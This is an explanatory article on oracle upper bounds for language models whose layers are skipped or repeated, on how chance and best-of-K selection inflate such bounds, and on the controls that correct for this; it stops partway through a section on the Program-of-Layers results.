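# Oracle upper bounds as evidence of ability that language models do not use by default

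## What an oracle bound measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Its test score is normally the share of questions it gets right when run in the ordinary way. An oracle bound is the share it gets right in at least one of many different runs. These runs may leave out some of the model's internal steps, repeat others, or draw answers at random. The score is called an "oracle" bound because identifying the correct run requires the answer key.

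Recent oracle bounds on language models lie far above the ordinary scores. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for a separate rearrangement of the model's layers for each question, and found one that corrected the answer for more than 60% of the questions the model had got wrong. Their follow-up with nearly the same title, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), concluded that the ordinary procedure "captures only a narrow subset of an LLM's latent reasoning capacity". "Latent" here refers to computation inside the network, not reasoning that the model writes out. On this reading, models have abilities that they do not use by default.

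Whether models have abilities they do not use by default matters to people who evaluate them. If a developer concludes from a low score that a model cannot do some dangerous task, but the score reflects only how the developer ran the model, the conclusion does not follow. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2026 experiments in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, and they call models "under-elicited" when they compute a correct answer internally but fail to state it. Whether a high oracle bound is evidence of under-elicitation depends on how the bound is calculated.

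### Layers, the residual stream and the default pass

Most of the models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer combines attention, which moves information between positions in the text, with a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. Qwen3-8B, an open model used in several of the studies, has 36 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

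A layer does not overwrite the vectors it receives. It computes a change and adds it to them, and the running total is the residual stream. Write h for the current state of the stream and f_ℓ(h) for the change that layer ℓ computes. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, then give ordinary inference as

h ← h + f_ℓ(h), for ℓ = 0, 1, …, D − 1,

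where D is the number of layers. This is the default pass: every layer once, in order. To write an answer of several tokens, the model goes through the stack again for each new token.

Each layer adds a value to the stream. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) skips a layer by setting that value to zero, so the stream passes to the next layer unchanged. A layer can also be repeated, because its output has the same dimensions as its input and can go straight back into the same layer or an earlier one. In a six-layer model, the default pass is the sequence (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5). The sequence (0, 1, 2, 4, 5) skips layer 3, and (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5) runs the block of layers 2 and 3 twice. Each such sequence is called a program. The model stays frozen, meaning that none of its trained weights change.

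Transformers can still make sensible predictions after layers are deleted or swapped, whereas image networks without residual connections cope badly with losing layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), deleting any single layer except the first almost imperceptibly raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, which kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. The exception was again the first layer, where interference was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues tentatively suggest that residual connections let training build many shallow sub-networks side by side, so the model does not depend heavily on any one path.

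A model's tolerance for skipped and repeated layers varies with depth. Westerhoff and colleagues skipped and repeated every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on six subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. Skipping or repeating blocks that included layers from both before and after layer 6 severely reduced accuracy. Skipping blocks past layer 25 was roughly harmless, and repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy. The study covers one model and one benchmark, and they call the result correlational. Still, an oracle bound needs little more than programs that leave the model working and change some of its answers.

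### A worked example

A configuration is one way of running a frozen model. It may be a program, a steering vector (a vector that the experimenter adds to the residual stream to shift the model's behaviour) or a number of random samples. The table below shows invented results for three configurations on four multiple-choice questions, with a tick for each correct answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Score |
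|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | B | D | A | C | |
| Default pass | B ✓ | A | C | B | 25% |
| Skip layer 20 | B ✓ | D ✓ | C | A | 50% |
| Repeat layers 18–22 | D | A | A ✓ | B | 25% |
| Oracle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 75% |

The default pass scores one in four. The best single configuration, skipping layer 20, scores two in four. The oracle bound is three in four, because at least one configuration outputs the right letter on every question except question 4. Headroom is the oracle bound minus the default score, which is 50 percentage points here.

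Without the answer key, the three answers to question 3 are just C, C and A, and nothing about them shows that A is right. A majority vote would return C, and over all four questions it scores 25%, no better than the default pass. The oracle would have counted question 3 as solved even if the key had been C, because it would have taken its answer from another row. The oracle row is therefore not a fourth way of running the model, and it can be filled in only after the other three rows are marked.

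A selector is a rule or small network that picks a configuration without seeing the answer; the papers often call it a router. Recovery is the share of the headroom that the selector obtains:

recovery = (selector's score − default score) / (oracle bound − default score).

A selector that always picks "skip layer 20" scores 50%, so its recovery is (50 − 25) / (75 − 25), or one half, even though it ignores the question. A selector therefore also needs to be compared with a fixed program, which is one program applied to every input. The experimenter has to choose the fixed program on separate questions, because picking the best row of the table after marking it also uses the answer key. Recovery is also unstable when headroom is small and undefined when headroom is zero. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) handles the same problem with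 a similar ratio by averaging it only over cases where the gap is not close to zero.

The other common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The attempts are usually random samples, in which the model draws each token according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. On the easiest of five levels of the mathematics set DART-Math, Li and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 model, with all its layers in their normal order, scores 48.9% with one sample and 65.2% with five. This is also an oracle bound, with samples as the configurations. The same papers also use pass@k for a selector's k top-ranked programs. A user could get the selector's pass@1 score, but could get its pass@5 score only with some way of knowing which of the five answers to keep.

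### Where the measure comes from

Oracle bounds are older than language models. Researchers who write solvers for hard combinatorial problems noticed long ago that different solvers do well on different problem instances, and asked how much they would gain by always choosing the best one. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, trace the idea to a 2001 proposal by Sutcliffe and Suttner for an ideal system that solves any problem at least one existing theorem prover can solve. The usual name, virtual best solver, seems to come from the 2009 SAT Competition, a contest for programs that decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. *SATzilla* (2011), which presents a selector for such solvers, instead uses "oracle" for a hypothetical version of the selector that makes every choice optimally and spends no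 time choosing.

The natural baseline is the single best solver, the one with the best average performance. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) ranks selectors by how much of the gap between the single best and the virtual best solver they close. This is an earlier version of recovery, with a stricter starting point: the single best solver instead of the default. In the table above, always skipping layer 20 recovers half the headroom over the default pass but closes none of the gap between the best single configuration and the oracle.

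Work on classifier ensembles, which combine many simple classifiers, adopted the same idea. *META-DES.Oracle* (2018) defines the oracle as an imaginary selector that always chooses a classifier that gave the correct label, if the pool has one. The oracle's accuracy can be far higher than that of any classifier in the pool. In *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015), the best of five very simple classifiers was right 53.5% of the time on a two-class problem and the others about half the time, while the oracle reached 99.5%. Five independent coin flips would include at least one correct guess about 97% of the time. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) warns that lucky hits inflate the oracle score in this way, and adds a stricter score that counts an item as correct only if the true label is among the N labels with the most votes.

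Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to a pool of 71 language models in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*. Their oracle picks whichever model predicts a given text best, and they stress that it "does not correspond to any realizable inference-time system".

A satisfying assignment is easy to check by substituting it into the formula. Someone with enough computers can therefore match the virtual best solver on satisfiable formulas by running every solver at once and stopping at the first checked solution. Running every configuration on a multiple-choice question produces a list of answers but doesn't show which one is correct. Without an independent check on the answers, such as tests for a piece of code, a user can't obtain the oracle score, however much computing they use.

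### Three claims that one number can suggest

Suppose an experiment gives a default score of 25% and an oracle bound of 75%. A reader might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that for most questions some configuration outputs the right answer, that it does so reliably, or that someone could choose it without knowing the answer.

The oracle bound shows that the right outputs occurred, provided the grading was sound. Li and colleagues call a program valid for an input if it yields a correct prediction, and Westerhoff and colleagues call it a rescuing program if the default pass also gets that input wrong. Both definitions depend only on the output. In the table, repeating layers 18 to 22 rescues question 3, and it would still count as a rescue if the extra pass had switched the model from one letter to another for reasons unrelated to the question.

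A success is reliable if it would recur with, for example, a new random draw or the answer options in a different order. Cameron and colleagues illustrate the problem with unreliable successes by imagining a portfolio made of many copies of one randomised solver. Choosing between identical copies cannot help, yet the best result from one run of each looks better with every copy added. They then measured the effect on 21 real randomised solvers, running each one 50 times on every instance. The usual calculation gave the virtual best solver an average penalised running time of 5,961 seconds. Picking, for each instance, the solver with the best average over its 50 runs gave 8,367 seconds. The single best solver needed 21,350 seconds, so the usual calculation had overstated the gap between it and the virtual best solver by about 15%. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) builds the correction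 into its definition of the oracle, which picks the algorithm with the best expected performance. A language model that always takes the most likely token will normally give the same answer each time, even if it was right by luck, so rerunning it does not test reliability. The experimenter has to vary something that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options.

A user needs a way to choose without knowing the answer, since anyone who already knows it doesn't need the model's. The survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) gives two conditions under which selection works well. The candidates must have complementary strengths, and the problem instances must have informative features that take little computation to obtain, from which a selector can learn which candidate suits which instance. A high oracle bound is at best evidence for the first condition. *Online local pool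 generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) describes experiments in which the pool was guaranteed to contain a competent classifier for each instance, but the selection methods still struggled to pick it. Štefánik and colleagues similarly conclude that the limit for layer programs is "not the existence of a better computation but recognising it".

Right outputs alone don't establish "latent reasoning capacity", because a large enough set of configurations that scrambled the answers would produce them too. But the capacity doesn't depend on having a working selector. A model could have an ability that some program reliably brings out, even if nobody yet knows how to find that program without the answer key. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability would have to take this case seriously, since someone might find a way to choose the program after the model's release.

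## What an oracle scores by chance

A model that picks answers at random on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time. If it gets five independent tries at each question, and one right answer is enough to count the question as solved, it will solve about three questions in four. An oracle bound can therefore be high even when every configuration picks answers at random.

To work out how high, let p_i be the probability that a configuration answers question i correctly, and assume that K configurations succeed or fail independently of each other. One configuration fails with probability 1 − p_i, and all K fail with probability (1 − p_i)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^K. The expected oracle bound is the mean of this quantity over the N questions:

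expected bound = (1/N) × Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^K].

For pure guessing, every p_i is one divided by the number of options, which gives these bounds:

| Configurations tried | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 76% | 41% |
| 10 | 94% | 65% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

A layer program involves no randomness if the model always takes the most likely token, but the formula still applies. p_i is then the share of programs in some large set that output the right answer to question i, and K is the number of programs the experimenter draws at random from that set. The formula doesn't depend on why a program gets the answer right.

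The expected bound depends on more than the default score. Suppose three models each score 50%. The first has an even chance of getting each question right, perhaps because it can always rule out two of the four options and then guesses. Its expected bound with five configurations is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. The second always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong, so its bound is 50% however many configurations the experimenter tries. The third has probabilities of a correct answer spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so its expected bound with K configurations is K/(K + 1), or 83% with five. The first model's 47 points of headroom show that its answers are less consistent than the second's, not that it knows more.

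For a given average accuracy, the bound is highest when the model is equally likely to answer each question correctly, because extra tries help most on questions where a single try usually fails. Real models are far from that extreme. The 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model that scored 48.9% with one sample on easy mathematics questions would have reached about 96% with five samples if its chance of success had been the same on every question. It reached 65.2%, so on many questions it must have been nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail.

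### The independence null

Researchers usually know how accurate each configuration is overall, but not its probability of success on each question. From the overall accuracies a_1, …, a_K they can calculate an independence null, the oracle bound they would expect if the configurations' successes had nothing to do with each other:

null = 1 − (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) … (1 − a_K).

In the previous section's invented table, the three configurations scored 25%, 50% and 25%. The null is 72% and the oracle scored 75%, a difference of less than one question. To estimate the null, Štefánik and colleagues shuffle each configuration's right and wrong marks among the questions within each exam subject, then recompute the oracle bound. They repeat this 20 times. Every configuration keeps its score in each subject, but the shuffling removes any tendency for configurations to succeed on the same questions.

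Real bounds usually fall below the null, as Štefánik and colleagues found at every training stage they measured. One reason is that questions differ in difficulty, so most configurations get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. Another is that layer programs share the same weights and run mostly the same layers, so they repeat many of each other's mistakes. Two configurations with 50% accuracy each have a null of 75%, but their oracle can score anywhere from 50%, if they succeed on exactly the same questions, to 100%, if each succeeds exactly where the other fails.

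Luck can raise an oracle bound even when the bound is below the null. Suppose every configuration knows the answers to the same half of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Each scores 62.5%, and the null for five of them is 99%. Their oracle gets the known half right plus 76% of the other half, for a total of 88%. This is well below the null, but all 25.6 points of headroom come from guessing. The null doesn't account for differences between questions, and measuring those requires running each question repeatedly.

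### How much the answer key adds

An oracle can also score above the null when none of its configurations has any ability. For example, four configurations could ignore the question and always output A, B, C and D respectively. If the key uses the four letters equally often, each configuration scores 25% and their null is 68%. The oracle over them scores 100%, but only because the answer key is used to choose the configuration for each question.

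In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of K configurations conveys at most log₂ K bits. Naming one of four equally likely options takes two bits, and naming one of ten takes 3.3. A pick among five configurations can convey up to 2.3 bits, which is enough to supply the whole answer to a four-option question. But if all five configurations output the same letter, choosing between them conveys nothing about the answer.

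Layer programs could act as a milder version of the four constant configurations. Skipping one block might push a model towards answering A, and repeating another might push it towards C. A bound above the null shows that configurations tend to succeed on different questions, but this could be because they have complementary strengths or because they prefer different letters. Reordering the options helps to separate these explanations, since a program that favours the letter C will still favour it when a different answer is listed there.

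The same reasoning limits the oracle score of configurations that ignore the question. When M answers are equally likely, K such configurations can cover at most K of them, so the oracle's average score is at most K/M. Four configurations are enough for a perfect score when there are four options, but a thousand configurations average at most 0.1% when there are a million possible answers.

### Picking the best of several noisy scores

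Luck inflates any result selected for being the best. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

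Their simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. The average gap would be 1.54 with ten such options and about 2.04 with thirty.

Disappointment shrinks if one option really is better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the paper's simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

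The same arithmetic applies to choosing a fixed program. If a program's true accuracy is 50%, its score on a test of 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points. If an experimenter tries thirty such programs and their errors are independent, the best will score about 60% on the test, then fall back to 50% on new questions. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. The chance formula for an oracle bound describes the same effect when the oracle chooses separately for each question. Each choice then rests on a single right or wrong mark, whose standard deviation is 50 points, so the first of the three imaginary models rises from 50% to 97% with only five configurations.

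Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull extreme values towards what the decision maker expected beforehand. Another remedy is cross-fitting, in which the experimenter picks the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares ways to correct the estimated value of a winning treatment and finds that cross-fitting works best when the treatments are similar. Layer programs that differ by one repeated block may well be similar enough for this to apply.

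Selecting a candidate without knowing the answer to the test question has the same problem. Štefánik and colleagues chose programs for grade-school mathematics problems by how well they did on worked examples. When they enlarged the pool from 5 to 95 programs, the oracle bound rose but the accuracy of the chosen programs fell. The larger pool was more likely to contain a program that answered correctly, but also more likely to contain one that scored well on the examples and then got the test question wrong.

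For combinatorial solvers, Cameron and colleagues derive the bias of the virtual best solver from the same product formula, replacing "answers correctly" with "solves the instance within t seconds". If a randomised solver's running time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of n independent runs takes 700/n seconds on average. With twenty copies, their imagined portfolio of identical solvers would therefore appear to need an average of 35 seconds.

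For the real solvers, over a wide range of time limits, the usual calculation gave an expected number of solved instances about 10% higher than the corrected calculation. Adding randomised solvers increased this bias, and averaging more runs of each solver reduced it. Solvers without randomness contribute almost nothing to the bias, because a second run takes about as long as the first.

### Larger pools of models

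The number of candidates also matters when the configurations are whole models. Huang, Ling and colleagues (*RouterEval*, 2025) collected the results of more than 8,500 language models on 12 benchmarks and asked how well an oracle would score if it sent each question to the best model in a pool. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, the oracle scored 89% with pools of three models and 92% with pools of five. They call this increase a "model-level scaling up phenomenon" and argue that even weak models can complement one another.

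Their most striking example is a pool of ten weak models, none of which scores above 30% on MMLU, whose oracle score is 95%. Ten independent random guessers would reach 94%, and ten independent models with exactly 30% accuracy would reach 97%. Huang and colleagues also selected the ten models to make the oracle score as high as possible. The 95% figure is therefore not evidence that the models have complementary knowledge, though they may have some.

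Huang and colleagues' scaling curves include simulated selectors that make the oracle's choice with some probability and otherwise pick a model at random. Because these selectors use the answer key part of the time, they too benefit from lucky successes as the pool grows. A selector that uses the key half the time scores about 75% on MMLU with pools of three or five models. The best selectors that Huang and colleagues trained to work without the key score 74% with three models and 70% with five, only slightly better than always using the best single model in the pool.

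Lu and colleagues measured their oracle's loss, which indicates how badly it predicts text, and extrapolated fitted curves to unlimited model size. The loss levels off at 2.21 for single models and at 1.25 for pools. Adding a model to a pool can never raise the oracle's loss, because the oracle doesn't have to use the new model. The improvement is less likely than RouterEval's to come from guessing, because the loss on a text adds up many token predictions and one lucky guess barely changes the total.

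### Prompts that force a chosen token

A configuration can also be a prompt, and the number of possible prompts is enormous. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for short strings of tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation when placed before a passage from Wikipedia. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b with strings of up to ten tokens. For strings of four or more tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that swaps tokens one at a time, guided by the model's gradients, to make the target more likely.

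The search succeeded in over 97% of 5,000 cases when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage. Reading this figure as an oracle bound would overstate the models' ability to predict the next token in Wikipedia, because the search was given the token in advance and also worked for wrong tokens. For each of 25 passages, Bhargava and colleagues tested the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely. At most one of the 75 was the true continuation, yet the search succeeded for at least 85% of the tokens tested in every model, and for 89% in Falcon-7b.

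Targets drawn evenly from the whole range of likelihoods were harder. The search reached 46% of them in Falcon-7b, so short prompts cannot force every token. For the targets it reached, the length of the prompt hardly depended on the token's initial likelihood. In some cases, four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely one.

Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so specifying one takes 16 bits. A string of ten tokens can carry 160 bits, ten times what the search needed to specify the answer. An experimenter has far fewer layer programs than prompts to choose from, but a multiple-choice answer also takes far fewer bits to specify.

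### Controls with the wrong answers

Bhargava and colleagues' wrong targets work as a control because they show how often the same search succeeds when there is no knowledge to find. Researchers who use probes had already faced this problem. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If it predicts well, the vectors may contain the property in a usable form, or the probe may have learned the task from its training labels.

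Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these explanations by training the same probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech. A probe could succeed at this task only by memorising the assignment. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the linear probe's result is much better evidence about ELMo.

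An oracle bound allows a similar control. When the default pass gets a four-option question wrong, the right answer and two wrong ones remain. The experimenter can search for a program that outputs the right answer, then search equally hard for one that outputs a particular one of the two wrong answers. If both searches succeed equally often, the programs change the model's answer regardless of which option is correct. If the right answer is easier to reach, the model has some relevant knowledge, but that knowledge may be modest, since the right answer might have been the default pass's second choice.

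Hewitt and Liang's argument for control tasks assumes that a model's vectors contain nothing that helps with random labels, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompt-based probing method scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels and so looked unselective, but the paper's other tests indicated that the method learned little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) considers both accuracy and the effort needed to extract the labels, measured as the length of a code. A penalty of log₂ K bits for each choice an oracle makes among K configurations would follow the same principle.

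A control must also preserve any simple pattern that could produce the result by itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still beat it. Štefánik and colleagues' shuffling within subjects serves a similar purpose, since some subjects are easier than others.

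### Results that guessing does not explain

Guessing is a poor explanation for a high oracle score when there are many possible answers. Štefánik and colleagues searched for layer programs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers and no multiple-choice options. The default pass solved 24.5% of the problems and the oracle solved 70%. A hundred programs that ignored the question and chose among a thousand equally likely numbers could together solve at most 10%.

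A model that has partly worked out a problem may have narrowed the answer to a few dozen numbers rather than a thousand, and changing the layers may then move it from one to another. If each program had a 1% chance of landing on the right number, a hundred independent tries would solve 63% of the problems that the default pass got wrong. The search solved 61%. The GSM8K result therefore counts against blind guessing, but less strongly against repeated tries among a few plausible answers. Longer answers, such as proofs or code, would be better evidence because they have so many parts that a model is unlikely to get them right by switching between a few plausible candidates.

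Experimenters can also make multiple-choice answers harder to guess by requiring the right answer several times. In a four-option version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, Štefánik and colleagues count a program as correct only if it picks the right grid under three different orderings of the options. Random guessing then succeeds 1.6% of the time. Their best rule for guessing from the content of the options succeeds 22% of the time, because reordering doesn't change that content. With 150 independent random guessers, at least one would succeed on 91% of the puzzles. Experimenters therefore have to decide whether a program counts as correct using different orderings from the ones they used to find it.

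Chance cannot explain a fixed program's gain if the gain lasts on questions not used to choose the program. The program gets one try at each question, so K is 1 and the chance formula reduces to the program's own accuracy.

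## Searches that rearrange a model's layers with the answer known

Most of the high oracle bounds for layer programs come from searches run separately for each question. A search edits the default order of the layers, runs the edited model on the question and checks the output against the answer key, then repeats this a hundred times or more. Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as Chain-of-Layers and applied it to other models in 2026 as Program-of-Layers.

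### How the search works

Both papers use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of programs by adding one edit at a time. The default program is the root of the tree. An edit either skips a block of one to four neighbouring layers or adds up to four extra copies of such a block. A program further down the tree combines all the edits on the branch that leads to it. Each trial has four steps:

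1. Start at the default program and follow the branch with the highest score until it reaches a program that the search can still extend.
2. Extend that program with a new edit.
3. Run the new program on the question. The reward is 1 if the output matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Add the reward, and one visit, to the record of every program on the branch.

The score in the first step is an upper confidence bound (UCB):

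UCB(P) = Q(P)/v(P) + c × √(ln V / v(P)) − λ × |P|/D.

Here v(P) is the number of trials that have passed through program P, Q(P) is the total reward from those trials, and V is the number of trials so far. |P| is the number of layers that P executes, counting repeats, and D is the number of layers in the model. The first term rewards branches that have produced correct answers. The second is large for branches with few visits, which stops the search from settling too early. The third penalises long programs.

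In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues ran 200 trials per question and set λ to 5. One time in ten, the search picked a random untried edit instead of the branch with the highest score. A λ of 5 penalizes length heavily. In a model with 36 layers, skipping eight of them raises a program's score by 5 × 8/36, or about 1.1. The first term of the score cannot exceed 1, so a short program that has always failed can outscore a full-length program that has always succeeded.

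The reward has little influence on the oracle bound. If the default pass gets a question wrong, every reward is 0 until some program outputs the right answer. Until then, the search chooses its edits by visit counts, program length and chance, none of which depends on the question. The oracle counts a question as solved after a single success, so later rewards cannot affect the bound. As far as the bound is concerned, the search amounts to working through a list of programs, drawn up without regard to the question, and checking each output against the key. The code that Li and colleagues later released starts every question's search from the same random seed, and Westerhoff and colleagues note that all questions on which no program succeeds therefore get the same tree.

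The search tries only a small fraction of the possible programs. Westerhoff and colleagues count 276 ways to edit Qwen3-8B once, by skipping or repeating one block of up to four layers, and there are tens of thousands of ways to combine two such edits. Two hundred trials cannot cover even the single edits. The search can therefore miss programs that work, and a longer search would give a bound at least as high.

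### A short search by hand

Suppose the six-layer model from the first section, whose default program is (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), answers 15 to a question whose correct answer is 12. Let λ be 5 and c be √2, a standard choice that Li and colleagues' released code also uses. To keep the example small, the search may try only two edits directly on the default program before it has to go deeper. The outputs are invented.

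| Trial | Edits | Program | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skip layer 4 | (0, 1, 2, 3, 5) | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | Repeat layers 2–3 | (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | Skip layer 4, repeat layer 2 | (0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5) | 12 | 1 |

After the second trial, the search chooses between the two branches. Each has one visit and no reward, so the first term is 0 for both and the second is √2 × √(ln 2), or 1.18. The length penalty is 5 × 5/6 = 4.17 for the program that skips a layer and 5 × 8/6 = 6.67 for the one that repeats two layers. Subtracting the penalties gives scores of −2.99 and −5.49, so the search extends the shorter program, and the new edit happens to produce the right answer.

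The oracle now counts the question as solved. If the search continues, the branch that skips layer 4 has one success in two visits and a score of −2.62, against −5.18 for the other branch. Even if every further trial on the first branch failed, the search would run more than 60 trials before returning to the second. The penalty has a milder effect in real models, where one layer is a smaller part of the model, but it pushes the search in the same direction.

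### Chain-of-Layers

In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues searched six models. These were the base and instruction-tuned versions of two LLaMA models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and of OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They drew 500 questions at random from each of seven sets: the five levels of DART-Math, plus ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice and unrelated to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

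The table gives the default score followed by the oracle bound, in per cent.

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | DART-Math, easiest | DART-Math, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B, base | 27.8 → 95.8 | 20.8 → 98.2 | 7.0 → 63.6 | 1.4 → 25.6 |
| LLaMA 3B, instruction-tuned | 39.8 → 95.8 | 37.4 → 98.2 | 13.0 → 81.0 | 14.4 → 44.0 |
| LLaMA 8B, base | 45.6 → 95.8 | 42.6 → 98.2 | 13.4 → 79.8 | 0.8 → 29.2 |
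| LLaMA 8B, instruction-tuned | 76.0 → 95.8 | 69.0 → 98.2 | 10.0 → 84.2 | 12.4 → 47.8 |
| OLMoE, base | 24.8 → 95.8 | 21.4 → 97.4 | 12.6 → 57.6 | 1.8 → 16.8 |
| OLMoE, instruction-tuned | 53.2 → 95.8 | 41.6 → 98.0 | 14.8 → 63.8 | 0.6 → 22.0 |

Li and colleagues report that the search corrected more than 60% of the answers the models had got wrong. Pooling all six models and seven question sets in their results gives about 53%. Averaging the share over the seven sets for the four LLaMA models alone gives about 61%, which may be closer to how they calculated it. These overall figures combine a correction rate of about 95% on the two multiple-choice sets with one of about 43% on DART-Math, where the model has to write its own answer.

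Li and colleagues also ran searches that could only skip layers or only repeat them. On ARC-Easy, skipping alone raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's score from 27.8% to 75.4%, and repeating alone raised it to 65.4%. Skipping did better than repeating in nearly all the ARC comparisons, but on the harder mathematics, which did better varied by model. Allowing both kinds of edit gave the highest bound in every case.

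For more than 75% of the questions the models already answered correctly, the search also found a shorter program that gave a correct answer. Programs that corrected a wrong answer were even shorter on average, and Li and colleagues conclude that the default pass suffers from severe "overthinking". The shortest 5% of successful programs used 20 to 22 layers in the 3-billion-parameter models and 22.5 to 25 in the larger ones, up to 30% fewer than the default. Successful programs skipped middle layers most often and almost never skipped the earliest ones.

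The length penalty weakens the case for overthinking. A search that spends most of its trials on short programs will mostly find short programs that work, even if longer ones work just as often. A test without this bias would sample equal numbers of short and long programs and compare their success rates. The result for questions the model already gets right is better supported, since it requires only that a shorter program exist. But it is also less surprising, because many models keep most of their accuracy with one layer removed.

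### One ceiling for six models

All six models have the same oracle bound on ARC-Easy, 95.8%, or 479 of the 500 questions. Their default scores range from 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would give, to 76.0%. On ARC-Challenge, the four LLaMA models share a bound of 98.2%, or 491 questions, and the two OLMoE models reach 487 and 490.

Saturation is a simpler explanation for the identical bounds than hidden ability. If the bound measured hidden ability, a model that normally scores at chance would need to have exactly as much of it as one that normally gets three questions in four right. With 200 tries at a four-option question, almost any set of programs that varies its answers will hit the right one, as the chance formula predicts. The narrower searches support this explanation, because the differences between the models disappear only when the search has the largest variety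 of programs. On ARC-Easy, the bounds still range from 75.4% to 92.8% with skipping alone and from 49.8% to 89.2% with repeating alone.

Saturation explains why the models share a ceiling, but not why the ceiling is 479 rather than 500, and Li and colleagues give no cause. Perhaps the same 21 questions could not be scored as correct whatever the model did, for example because they labelled their options 1 to 4 while the prompt or the grading code required a letter. A mistake in the answer key would be a poorer explanation, since a search that can reach every letter would also reach a wrong letter in the key. These explanations are inferred only from the totals, which do not show whether the 21 questions were the same for each model. Anyone with the individual results could check by listing the unsolved questions.

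On DART-Math, by contrast, the bounds range from 57.6% to 84.2% on the easiest level and from 16.8% to 47.8% on the hardest. Every model's bound is lower on the hardest level than on the easiest, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA models have higher bounds than their 3-billion-parameter counterparts on all five levels. The bounds therefore carry some information about the models and the questions, although that information could be about how close the models' wrong answers are to the right ones.

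The default scores on DART-Math look odd by comparison. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scores 10.0% on the easiest level and 12.4% on the hardest, and on the easiest level it does worse than the smaller instruction-tuned model. Difficulty can't be what limits the larger model, since it does slightly better on the hardest questions than on the easiest. Something else probably lowered these scores, such as the format of the models' answers, and a program that removed such an obstacle would appear to improve mathematical ability greatly.

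### Program-of-Layers

For the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice questions from the search and used only DART-Math, with four models. They prompted the models to give only the final answer, with no written reasoning, so any improvement had to come from computation inside the layers or from the form of the answer. The table gives percentage scores for the default pass and the three kinds of search.

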